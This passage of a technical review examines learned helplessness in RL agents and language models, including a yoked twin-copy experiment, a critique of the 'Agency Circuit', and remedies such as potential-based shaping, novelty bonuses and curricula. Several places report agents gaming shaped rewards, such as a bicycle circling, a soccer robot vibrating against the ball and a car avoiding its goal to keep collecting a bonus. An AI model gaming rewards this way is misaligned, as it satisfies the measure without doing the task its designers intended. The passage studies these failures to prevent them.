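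The copies played a text game in which they gave two answers, each A or B. One copy had control over its reward, earning 1 point with probability 0.9 if it answered B and then A, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Its yoked twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Either copy lost 0.2 points if it answered B first, to represent the effort of pressing a panel.

Over eight pairs and 4,096 episodes, the copies with control gave the rewarded answer 4,039 times and the yoked copies 634 times. The yoked copies gave the sequence A, A in 2,369 episodes, compared with 23 for the copies with control. It was one of two answer sequences that carried no penalty.

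Inaction was the best response available to the yoked copies, even though it looks like giving up. Their answers didn't affect their rewards, so answering B first could only lose them 0.2 points. Their inaction doesn't yet show whether they could learn to act when acting improved their rewards.

To find out, Schulz kept only each copy's weights and trained the copies on a new version of the game with different symbols. The copies with control learned faster in all eight pairs. Averaged over the measurements during training, they improved by 4.02 percentage points more than their yoked twins. On two answer sequences that had never been the rewarded one, they started behind but were ahead after four updates. After 16 updates, however, the yoked copies had caught up and both groups were close to the maximum score, whereas most of the yoked dogs hardly escaped at all.

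The difference also appeared with eight newly trained starting models (3.02 points) and with a model about three times as large (3.90 points).

### A benefit of control, with little harm from its absence

Schulz also trained reference copies that learned nothing from rewards during the first game. They serve as a baseline, similar to the dogs that received no shocks. The table compares each experiment with its baseline. A higher number is worse for the dogs and better for the copies.

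| | With control | Without control |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs: extra failures in ten trials, compared with no shocks | +0.38 | +5.00 |
| Copies: extra improvement, compared with no reward training | +3.81 points | +0.56 points |

The dogs and the language model showed nearly opposite patterns. Dogs that could control the shocks did no better than dogs that received none, while lacking control did serious harm. In the language model, having control helped, and the small difference for the yoked copies, which lacked control, was compatible with zero. Schulz notes that this partly fits the newer explanation of helplessness, because the important learning happens in the subject with control. But in animals that learning suppresses a stress reaction, which the model doesn't have.

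Another reason not to expect the same harm is that the yoked copies were not failing. Their twins gave the rewarded answer nearly every time, so both received a reward in about 89% of episodes. The experiment removed control while keeping rewards frequent, and in Teodorescu and Erev's experiment people with frequent rewards also recovered quickly. To learn what sustained failure does, someone would have to repeat the experiment with rare rewards or frequent penalties.

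### Was it control or practice?

The copies with control had also practised different answers. When Schulz trained further copies on those same answers without the individual rewards, they gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, close to the 3.81 points that the copies with control gained. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from practising those answers.

A second experiment removed this difference. Schulz wrote all the answers in advance, so both copies in a pair trained on identical answers in the same order. Each batch of eight episodes contained two rewards. One copy received them only after the sequence B, A, while the other received them in episodes chosen without regard to the answers. No answer was penalized.

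The new task had three steps, three options at each step and different symbols. The copies whose rewards had followed their answers improved 8.67 points more than their counterparts over the first eight updates and did better in all 16 pairs. They also started 2.92 points higher. Schulz doesn't count this head start as learning, but it may have affected how fast they improved.

Neither copy chose its answers in this experiment, so "control" means only that the rewards depended on the answers. The result might not require even that dependence. Rewarding the same sequence every time pushes the weights in a consistent direction, while rewarding random sequences pushes them back and forth, and Schulz leaves open whether any consistent training would give the same advantage. Only the first experiment included a comparison with reference copies, so this one doesn't show how much of the gap is benefit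 and how much is harm.

The evidence comes from two small models playing button games, with 64 training updates in the first phase. In the smaller model, training could change only 37.7 million parameters, all in the last four of 28 layers. The effect is consistent across pairs, but it may not be the same in large models or long training runs.

### An agent with a helplessness detector

In *The Agency Circuit*, Shahid (2026) applied the idea of helplessness more directly, by building a detector for it. The paper describes an agent in a grid of 400 squares that receives 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per ordinary step. A block of 25 squares in the middle is a trap, where every move brings a larger penalty. Shahid reports that two ordinary agents, one with a curiosity bonus, got stuck there and almost never reached the goal.

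The Agency Circuit adds three parts to the ordinary agent:

1. A network looks at the last 50 steps and estimates how bad the next 20 will be. Its output, h, runs from 0 to 1 and serves as a measure of helplessness.
2. A control value, c, reduces this measure to h × (1 − c).
3. If the result exceeds 0.8, the agent is in the trap, and ten steps have passed since the last intervention, the system forces a random move. This raises c toward 1, after which c shrinks by 0.5% per step.

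With these additions, the agent reached the goal at a high rate. Shahid argues that the forced moves restore the agent's belief that its actions matter.

That explanation has some precedent in the dog experiments. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, treated four dogs that had stopped trying to escape. They removed the barrier and called to the dogs from the safe side, which was enough to get one of them to cross. They had to drag the other three across on leashes repeatedly until the dogs began to move on their own. All four then escaped or avoided the shock on every trial.

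Each time the researchers dragged a dog across, the shock ended or never came, so the dog experienced an action that worked. But the Agency Circuit's forced moves go in a random direction and usually leave the agent in the trap.

### Does the Agency Circuit work as described?

In the published algorithm, the part of the agent that chooses ordinary moves takes only the agent's position as input, not the control value c. Raising c can delay the next forced move, but it can't make the agent more likely to act on its own.

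Forced moves are also rare. If a forced move raises c close to 1, another can't occur until c falls below 0.2, which takes about 320 steps, and an episode lasts at most 500. During training, the ordinary agent already makes at least 10% of its moves at random from the same four directions, or about 32 in 320 steps. It is hard to see why one more would rescue it. Success did fall when Shahid set the threshold too high for the system to intervene when needed, so the interventions seem to help, but the stated mechanism doesn't explain how.

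Another of Shahid's tests makes the puzzle harder. In a modified trap, any move sends the agent back to the start. A forced move therefore has the same effect as an ordinary one, yet Shahid reports that the Agency Circuit still succeeded at a high rate. In this version, its success must come from a route that avoids the trap.

The ordinary agents' failure is odd too. Most passive agents settle somewhere safe, but this trap is one of the worst places on the grid. With Shahid's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that stays forever at 0.1 points per step loses 10 points. One that walks out from the centre and then wanders forever loses about 1.3, as long as it doesn't hit walls. An agent that had learned these values correctly would leave even if it had never found the goal. The ordinary agents also had no action for waiting, so their "inaction" was movement in a repetitive loop.

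The size of the penalty is uncertain because Shahid's text gives it as 0.1 points per step, but a figure gives it as 2. The detector also receives the trap's location, while the ordinary agents do not. A fairer comparison would force an agent to make the same number of random moves in the trap without estimating helplessness.

Shahid also did not train an identical agent in a grid without the trap, so it is unclear whether the punishment caused the ordinary agents to fail or whether they would have struggled to find the goal anyway.

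Shahid cites a 2016 paper by Huys and Dayan in *PLoS Computational Biology* as a computational model of learned helplessness, but searches for its title and article number don't find it. *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* (Dayan and Huys, 2008) is the nearest match in that journal, and it models how serotonin might cut short unpleasant chains of thought. The cited paper may still exist, and Shahid's experiments don't depend on it.

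### What evidence would justify the name?

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) reviewed 43 studies, most of which describe machines in psychiatric terms. They propose three tests for the claim that a machine's state corresponds to a human one.

- **Cause:** An identical copy that didn't go through the same experience should lack the change.
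- **Alternatives:** Researchers should rule out other explanations. A language model, for example, may simply be continuing a familiar story about giving up.
- **Correspondence:** The results should match one theory of the human condition and contradict its rivals, as the experiment with silenced rats did.

Eleven studies fully passed the test of cause, and 25 passed it in part. Three compared rival theories, but none did so conclusively. No study passed all three tests.

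Agents that seem to lose heart after reading a record of their own failures may be repeating a familiar story from their training text, which makes their behavior hard to interpret. Schulz and Scheuber illustrate this problem with a study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a *person* would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted both changes, including their size. The original result therefore can't show whether GPT-4 had something like anxiety or was producing the answers its training text made likely.

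By these standards, the Agency Circuit does not establish cause, because Shahid compared it with agents of a different design. Its agents never trained on text, so it avoids the problem of familiar stories. Schulz's twin copies provide the right comparison for cause, but Schulz and Scheuber say that study has not been tested for familiar stories. They suggest giving the original model a written account of the training instead of the training itself, and checking whether it also learns faster. Such a small model seems unlikely to learn faster this way, but nobody has tried it.

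Schulz is an author of both the review and one of the 43 studies it covers. Two language models rated the studies and agreed on the overall classification of 41, but no human checked the ratings.

A convincing test of helplessness in agents would need three identical copies of an agent. The first would face penalties it could end, the second would receive the same penalties with no way to end them, and the third would receive none. All three would then try a new, solvable task. If only the second copy stopped trying, the result would match the dogs'. Deciding between the two explanations would also require intervening inside the network.

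### Which parts of the comparison hold?

The most reliable similarity is that passivity prevents the experience that could end it. A dog that doesn't jump never finds out that jumping works, just as the agents in the invisible-path maze never found the goal. In both dogs and agents, passivity can also persist after a success. Some helpless dogs jumped the barrier, ended the shock, and then went back to enduring it. Matheron and colleagues' stuck agents kept finding the reward without learning to seek it, although a known fault in the agents' learning rule explains this.

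The cause of the passivity matches learned helplessness less closely. Dogs that could control the shocks did not become passive, but penalties and rare rewards can make an agent passive even when it has full control. In the maze, for example, the agent's own steps determined every penalty.

The two also differ in their starting behavior. An untrained agent usually acts more or less at random, so it has no passive default for control to suppress. If it ends up doing nothing, it has usually learned in training that doing nothing earns more reward. This is closer to the original explanation of helplessness, which the rat experiments contradicted, than to the one that replaced it. Even so, learning that trying earns less reward on average is different from learning that actions have no effect.

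Helplessness in animals also spreads to new situations. The dogs received shocks in a harness and later failed to escape shocks in a box, where they needed a different response. Most experiments on passive agents test them only on the task that made them passive. The models trained by Che and colleagues come closest to showing this spread. Penalties on hard questions made them refuse easy ones too, but both kinds of question belonged to the same task.

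Early success protects both animals and agents. Matheron and colleagues' agents learned from it where the reward was, but in animals the protection carries over to unrelated harm. Baratta and colleagues describe male rats that had control over shocks and, a week later, resisted the effects of being defeated by another rat in a different part of the building. Schulz's copies are the nearest equivalent among agents because control in one game helped them learn another, but the experiment didn't test whether that control would keep them trying after repeated failure.

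## Can a better reward get a passive agent moving?

Changing the reward can get a passive agent moving, but carelessly chosen extra rewards often produce pointless activity. One kind of extra reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. It can help an agent that has overlooked something better than waiting, but not one for which waiting is best.

### Paying for progress

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards during training to guide an agent. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, base these rewards on a potential, a number Φ(s) that the designer attaches to each state s to indicate how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

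F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent is 10 squares from a goal, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, and γ is 0.99.

| Move | Calculation | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| One square closer | 0.99 × (−9) + 10 | +1.09 |
| Standing still | 0.99 × (−10) + 10 | +0.10 |
| One square further away | 0.99 × (−11) + 10 | −0.89 |

It seems odd to pay a passive agent 0.10 points for standing still. To see why this does no harm in theory, add up the discounted extra rewards over an episode:

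[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contains −γΦ(s₁), so these terms cancel. The same happens at every later step, so after N steps only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. The second is the same for every policy, because the agent doesn't choose where it starts. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

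In the example, that amount is 10 points. An agent that stands still forever earns 0.10 per step, which adds up to 10 after discounting. An agent that walks straight to the goal also earns 10 in extra rewards, just sooner, so only the original reward makes one policy better than the other.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other form of extra reward may change which policy is best.

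### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they say they first rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point.

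Klassen reduces the problem to a short path where the agent loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back loses 1. Going back and forth then earns 1 point per round trip, so an agent that does this long enough earns more than by finishing. If the bonus comes from a potential instead, a move back loses an extra 3 points, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before shaping.

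Other rewards for activity go wrong in the same way. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a robot soccer player that earns a reward for getting the ball. It "vibrates" against the ball to touch it again and again, and never tries to score.

*Distributed Soft Actor-Critic with Multivariate Reward Representation and Knowledge Distillation* (2019) describes agents controlling a simulated walker that did not move early in training, so the researchers added a bonus for the speed of the pelvis. They also tried a bonus for bending the knees, but dropped it after finding that a large bonus got the agents stuck constantly bending their knees and a small one had no effect.

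One team in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019), a collection of competition entries, raised the penalty for not moving, which was originally so low that agents stood still. The team multiplied it by 8, up to a maximum of 12, so that standing still scored slightly below zero while walking at the right speed still earned 10. It added only penalties because agents had chased "fake rewards" when it tried positive ones. But an agent that loses points at every step early in training may do better by ending the episode.

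### What happens when the episode ends

The proof above lets the episode run forever. Real training episodes stop, and the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) can then change the best policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.99, entering the first earns the agent 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9, and entering the second earns it 0.99 × 1,000 = 990.

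The same error can make waiting optimal. Suppose the potential is 20 minus the distance, the goal pays 1 point, and the designer sets the potential to zero at the goal but not when time runs out. An agent that waits next to the goal for the rest of a 100-step episode ends with a leftover of 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 19, or about 7 points. An agent that enters the goal has no leftover and gets at most 1 point for finishing.

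Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it in the middle of another episode.

### Why standing still can win anyway

Even with the right ending, the theorem only guarantees which policy is best. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find it quickly.

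In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that shaping is equivalent to giving a Q-learning agent a first guess about the value of each state. The proof compares two agents with the same experiences, one that receives the shaping rewards and one that doesn't but whose starting estimates are each higher by Φ(s). Both agents make exactly the same updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, which is true of almost all methods in use.

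Starting with high estimates of each action's value gets an agent moving. If every estimate starts at 1, the learning rate is 0.3, the discount factor is 0.99 and standing still earns nothing, one step of standing still lowers the estimate for that action to 0.997, so every untried move now looks better than standing still.

A low first guess can do the opposite. In the example with the goal 10 squares away, a potential of −10 is equivalent to starting every estimate in that state at −10, which is far too low if the only real reward is 1 point at the goal. If the agent's first action is to stand still, its estimate for standing still rises by 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03. Standing still now looks better than the moves it hasn't tried, so it keeps standing still until random exploration makes it try something else. According to Wiewiora, an agent that starts with low estimates may need time exponential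 in the size of the task to find the goal. In tasks without randomness, high starting estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

Whether a potential is too low depends on the task's own reward. If every step costs 1 point, standing still scores −1 + 0.10 = −0.90 and a step forward scores +0.09, so the same potential encourages the agent to move forward.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) corrects the mismatch by adding a constant to every potential except the one at the end of an episode. If the goal gives a reward of 1 and estimates start at zero, a potential of 1 − distance/20 would work. Ten squares from the goal, a step forward earns about 0.04, standing still loses 0.005 and a step back loses about 0.05. Entering the goal from the next square earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, so the last step is also worth taking.

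Their experiments show how much an agent's starting estimates matter. In a grid of 625 squares, they used the true value of each state as the potential, which is the best possible choice. Agents whose estimates started at −1 or +1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps, while agents that started at zero learned it quickly. In another test, where only the goal gave a reward, they combined three starting values with different constants, and only the matching constant led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

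The correction can also leave an agent stuck. When each step in the grid carried a 1-point penalty, the matching constant lowered all the potentials by about 20, and the potential then jumped back to zero at the end of the episode. Any ending, including running out of time, therefore gave a large reward. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out and never learned to reach the goal. Müller and Kudenko did not see this problem when they trained neural networks on Mountain Car, where the matching constant gave the best results.

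### Paying for novelty

An exploration bonus rewards the agent for finding something new, so unlike shaping, it doesn't require any idea of where progress lies. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes the main approach, which trains the agent on a weighted sum of the task's reward and the bonus.

A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state, for example in proportion to 1/√n on the nth visit. Suppose the bonus is 0.02 on the first visit and each wrong step carries a penalty of 0.01. Moving to a new square then yields a net reward of 0.01 even if the step is wrong. Resting on one square yields 0.02 at first, 0.01 on the fourth step and less after that, so from the fifth step on, the agent gets more reward by moving to a new square. A bonus can thus dislodge an agent from a spot where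 waiting carries no penalty, as it did in the invisible-path maze.

Some bonuses are based on prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict the results of its actions and gets a larger bonus where the predictions are worse. Seurin, Strub and colleagues (2021) point out in *Don't Do What Doesn't Matter* that this bonus fades as the model improves.

A fading bonus is a problem if the agent is in a trap it has already visited many times. After 10,000 visits, the count-based bonus in the example has fallen to 0.0002, far less than the penalty for a wrong step. The bonus for an unexplored square is still the full 0.02, but if the agent has to cross ten familiar squares to reach one, at a penalty of 0.01 each, the penalties add up to 0.1, five times the bonus for the first new square.

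A bonus for novelty within an episode avoids this because the count resets every episode. But the bonus never goes away, so it can keep distracting an agent that has already learned the task.

Random events cause the opposite problem. Suppose a screen shows one of two pictures at random. The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5, so its squared error stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. An agent that earns a bonus for prediction errors can sit in front of the screen forever, which researchers call the noisy TV problem. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) note in *BAMDP Shaping* that rewarding accurate predictions instead doesn't solve this, because the agent may then stare at a blank wall.

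Seurin and colleagues reward actions instead of places. Their method records how often each action changes anything, and pays most for successfully using one that rarely does, such as picking up a key. The bonus before any reduction for repeat visits is

(η^(1 − E/U) − 1) / (η − 1)

where U is the number of times the agent has used the action, E is the number of times it had an effect, and η is a setting. If η is 10, an action that works 5% of the time earns 0.88 when it works, and one that works 95% of the time earns 0.014. An action that changes nothing earns zero, so waiting never pays. In a set of grid worlds with keys and locked doors, agents needed between half and a tenth as much experience as with other methods. An agent could still collect the bonus by repeatedly picking up and dropping a ball, although the reward shrinks each time it returns to the same state within an episode.

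### When a bonus leaves good behaviour intact

Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover most exploration bonuses, because these bonuses depend on what the agent has seen before as well as on its current state. Lidayan and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that depend on the whole training history, so a potential can reflect how much the agent has learned as well as where it is.

They proved that a bonus of this kind eventually does almost no harm if its potential never falls and has an upper limit. The bonuses again cancel over an episode, leaving the potential at the end. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, after which no policy can gain much by trying to raise it.

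For example, the researchers gave an agent 100 levers, one of which was worth 10 points, and used the number of different levers it had tried as the potential. The agent tried more levers than an agent without a bonus, and still learned to pull the right one every time. Once it has tried all 100, the bonus is the same whichever lever it pulls. With an entropy bonus instead, the agent kept switching between the right lever and others.

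They also tested three extra rewards in Mountain Car, with ten training runs for each:

- **The car's current distance from the bottom of the valley.** The car explored further at first, but then learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the extra reward.
- **The same distance as an ordinary potential.** This left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the car learn, possibly because it lost points whenever it rolled back down, which it has to do to build up speed.
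- **The greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed, as a potential.** The car reached the goal sooner and kept doing so.

The second result matters most for passive agents, because it shows that a safe extra reward can be useless. The third worked because it didn't penalize the car for rolling back. But the upper limit that makes such a bonus safe also means it runs out. If the agent hasn't found the real reward by then, the bonus gives it no further reason to look.

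In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) convert existing bonuses into a form that preserves the set of best policies. In two grid tasks, the converted bonuses kept agents from settling on a worse policy and could speed up training. Lidayan and colleagues object that the method cancels all of an episode's bonuses at its last step, although what the agent learned is still useful in the next episode. But their own method requires a designer to find a suitable potential by hand, and ordinary prediction error doesn't qualify because it can go down as well as up.

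### Making failure cheaper at first

Sometimes reducing penalties early in training is enough to get an agent moving, without any extra reward. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) reports that high penalties on the force and speed of a robot's joints made it stand still, while low ones produced unnatural movements. The designers therefore started with low penalties and raised them during training. They kept the main objective, such as moving at the right speed, at full strength throughout.

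*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same idea for a four-legged robot that could learn to stand still to avoid penalties. Its reward is

r = r_vel − k × r_pen

Here r_vel is the reward for following the commanded speed, r_pen is the sum of the penalties, and k rises steadily from 0 to 1.

Suppose a robot early in training earns 0.4 per step for following the command and incurs 0.8 in penalties, which are multiplied by k, while standing still earns 0. Moving is worthwhile only while k is below 0.5. If the robot has improved to 0.9 in reward and 0.6 in penalties by the time k reaches 0.5, it will keep moving even under full penalties (k = 1). If it hasn't improved, it will be better off standing still as soon as k passes 0.5. The penalties therefore shouldn't rise faster than the robot's skill.

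Designers can also permanently remove the penalty on small movements. In *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation* (2025), a simulated humanoid with a simple penalty on the size of its actions moved less and less over training, until it looked "dead". The fix is to penalize only the part of an action above a threshold. With the suggested threshold of 0.5 and weight of 0.2, an action of 0.4 gets no penalty, and an action of 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.018.

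A robot may also put off moving because of discounting. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot earned its main reward only for being near a target at the end of the episode. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run, presumably because discounting reduces the penalty for later effort. The designers added a small penalty for waiting far from the target. They also used an exploration reward that disappeared after a few rounds of training, so it couldn't affect the final policy's incentives.

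*Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) trains a program that chooses scientific experiments one at a time and decides when to stop. Each experiment has a cost, and the paper compares ordinary training with a curriculum that lowers the cost at first. When each experiment cost 0.8, the program continued for longer after training with the curriculum, which had kept it experimenting early in training, but the final rewards were similar. When the cost depended on the choice of experiment, both methods led the program to stop at about the same point. Reducing the cost of failure early in training can thus change whether an agent ends up active or passive, but the active policy isn't necessarily better.

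### Choosing a remedy

A correct shaping term can't get an agent moving when inaction is optimal. In Jueng's grid with a 20-point pit, shaping changes the returns from the pit and the goal by the same amount, so a fully trained agent will still jump into the pit. With a 5-point pit, the goal is already worth more, and shaping could help the agent find the goal.

Phasing in a penalty has the same limit, because the agent ends up with the original reward. Phasing would only delay when the agent stops on the 100-step task, which isn't worth trying even when success is certain. The designer has to change the reward permanently, for example by reducing the penalty for each step or penalizing inaction more.

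If acting would already earn more reward than doing nothing, the best change to the reward depends on what keeps the agent from discovering this. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress, suits tasks where the designer can recognise progress, as long as it doesn't make standing still look like an improvement to an untrained agent. Where nobody knows what progress looks like, a novelty bonus is more useful, preferably one that random events can't keep triggering. A robot that stands still because its first clumsy movements are penalised too heavily may only need lower penalties until it can walk.

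## Can easier tasks restart learning?

Easier tasks can restart learning if the agent sometimes succeeds at them and if they require the same skills as the hard task. Engineers can move the agent closer to the goal, give it part of the solution or add simpler problems to its training. They then reduce the help as the agent improves.

### Starting next to the goal

Suppose success takes five correct actions in a row, with four options at each step. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If it starts one step from the goal, it succeeds a quarter of the time, frequently enough to learn the last step. Once it gets that step right 90% of the time, it can start two steps away and succeed in 0.25 × 0.9 = 23% of attempts. Even from five steps away, it would succeed 0.25 × 0.9⁴ = 16% of the time if it had learned the last four steps equally well.

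A reverse curriculum starts the agent near the goal and gradually moves the start farther away. According to the survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), an early version moved the start back one step at a time and judged the distance by how large the goal looked in a camera image. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) automated the process. Its algorithm finds new starting points by taking short random walks from the current ones, and keeps those where the agent's average return is neither too low nor too high.

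A reverse curriculum could help the agents in Jueng's grid that jumped into the 5-point pit, because starting near the goal would let them discover the goal's higher reward. But engineers must be able to place the agent there, which is easier in a simulation than in the real world. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that the starting points may be a biased sample, so the agent can learn to handle little beyond them.

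### Counting a failure as a different success

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, changes the goal instead of the starting point. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to the edge of a table but leaves it in the middle. The training program relabels the attempt as if the middle had been the goal, so it counts as a success. The policy receives the goal as an input, so it can learn from such attempts how to reach different places. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains that this creates a curriculum without anyone designing one, since the relabelled goals tend to get closer to the real one as the agent improves.

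Relabelling still depends on exploration. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal through random actions falls exponentially with the distance to the goal, so the agent may never experience a real success. Relabelling would help even less if the agent had stopped moving, because the only goal it would achieve is staying where it is.

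### A graph search with no successes

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a language model that never solved its task. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten points long. The model had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and only a completely correct path earned a reward.

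A version of GRPO failed, as expected, because every attempt received the same reward. Three published methods meant for difficult tasks also failed:

- **VinePPO** scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the model's chance of success. To estimate that chance, it has the model finish the answer several times from before the step and several times from after it. All of these attempts failed, so every step scored zero.
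- **Rewarding Progress** uses a second policy to finish the answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, which gave roughly half of the steps a nonzero score. The model still never succeeded, and its answers often turned into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers behaved too differently from the model.
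- **Best-of-N fine-tuning** trains the model to succeed at least once in several attempts. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula pushes very strongly against the failed answers. On a smaller graph, this also led to repeated characters. A stronger drift penalty kept training stable, but the model still learned nothing.

Two of the remedies did harm because they led the model to repeat characters or words instead of searching the graph. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches of three points, which the model could solve about 20% of the time before training. They failed on the hard graphs because the model had no occasional successes to learn from.

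Adding easier graphs solved the problem. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five points, the model eventually learned to solve the hard ones too, using the same GRPO-style training. One of the helpers had trained only on these easier graphs, yet it had a 65% success rate on the hard ones.

But from some easier graphs, the model learned methods that failed on the hard ones. With two branches of five points, it learned to check only two branches before answering. With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases, it solved the easy half of its training set and none of the hard half. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all three easier types with the hard graphs, the model learned to solve all four types. An engineer may therefore not need to know in advance which easier tasks will help.

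This evidence comes from one task and one small model. A program can generate graphs of any size, but it is less clear what an easier version of a research problem would be, or whether it would require the same skills. In a blog post on the same study, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) report that training on a stronger model's successful solutions also helped, although it can bias later training toward similar solutions.

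### Revealing part of the solution

*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts a language model partway through a worked solution. At first, the model has to write only the end. The starting point then moves back until the model has to solve the whole problem.

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) adjusts the length of the revealed part, called a prefix, throughout training. A longer prefix usually makes the problem easier. Beliaev aims for a success rate of about 50%, where a group of attempts gives the most pairs of right and wrong answers to compare. One success in eight attempts gives 1 × 7 = 7 pairs, while four give 4 × 4 = 16.

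As the model improves, a prefix of fixed length becomes too helpful. Every ten training steps, the program therefore measures the recent success rate, k, and sets a new share of the solution to reveal:

new share = s + (0.5 − k) × (s − s′) / (k − k′)

Here s is the current share, and s′ and k′ are the previous share and success rate. The formula fits a straight line through the last two measurements and finds the share at which the success rate would be 50%. If revealing 60% of the solution led to 70% success and revealing 55% led to 64%, that share is 43%. The program limits each change to five percentage points, so it would reveal 50% of the solution next.

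Harder problems get up to 15 points more than this share and easier ones up to 15 points less. Over the last fifth of training, the program reduces all prefixes to zero.

### Hints written by a model

A hint can suggest an approach without giving any of the solution's text. In *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the model write its own hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the model gets the reference solution, turns it into a short plan and tries again with only the plan. If those attempts all fail too, it writes a more detailed plan, up to a third level of detail.

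With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B failed to solve 40% of its training problems even once during training. With hints, this share fell only to 30%. The stronger Qwen3-4B had little room to improve, with 1.3% never solved under GRPO and 1.0% with hints.

Xia and colleagues train a second model to write the hints, based on the reference solution and one of the failed attempts. They want to avoid hints that do the difficult part of the work, so they measure how much a correct solution depends on the hint:

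reliance = log P(solution | problem and hint) − log P(solution | problem)

A model's success rate without the hint is provably at least its success rate with the hint times e^(−reliance), where reliance is averaged over correct solutions. If the model succeeds 50% of the time with a hint and the reliance is 2, it must succeed at least 6.8% of the time without it. At a reliance of 6, that minimum falls to 0.12%.

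This guarantee describes the model at one moment, so it doesn't show that training with the hint will improve the model's unaided performance. It is also weak for long solutions, because a reliance of 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over 1,000 tokens. In practice, Xia and colleagues use the average reliance per token as a penalty when they train the hint writer.

The penalty changed the hints. For one geometry problem, the hint writer trained with the penalty suggested expressing an intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. A hint writer trained without the penalty gave detailed instructions for setting up the equations. With the detailed hint, 38% of attempts succeeded, compared with 13% with the other hint, but the detailed hint left less for the model to work out.

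### A better-informed copy and temporary weights

Engineers can also train the model to imitate a copy of itself that has help, instead of putting the help in the model's own prompt. *HDPO* (Ding, 2026) gives the copy the correct solution whenever all of the model's own attempts fail. It keeps only the copy's correct answers, then trains the model, which doesn't see the solution, to match the copy's probability for each next token. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output probabilities.

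Ding's later method, LSPO, provides help through a small set of extra weights called an adapter. When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, the program briefly trains the adapter on the worked solution and lets the model try again with it attached. The program then replaces failed answers in the training batch with the new correct ones, adjusting for the adapter's effect on their probabilities. Finally, it updates only the main model and discards the adapter.

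Across five runs, the adapter produced at least one correct answer in 43% of the groups that had failed completely. Only 5.8% of the new attempts succeeded, but one success in a group is enough to give GRPO a learning signal. Some of these successes may have been lucky guesses, which Ding says are more likely when most answers are small whole numbers.

### What remains without the help?

The table gives the accuracy of each model without prefixes, hints, solutions or adapters. Only the two hint methods use the same models and tests, so most of the gains are not directly comparable.

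| Help during training | Model and test | After GRPO | After training with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted prefixes | Qwen3-1.7B, hard maths problems | 30.1% | 48.2% |
| Hints written by the model itself | Llama-3.2-3B, six maths tests | 21.9% | 23.9% |
| Hints from a second model | Llama-3.2-3B, six maths tests | 21.9% | 24.6% |
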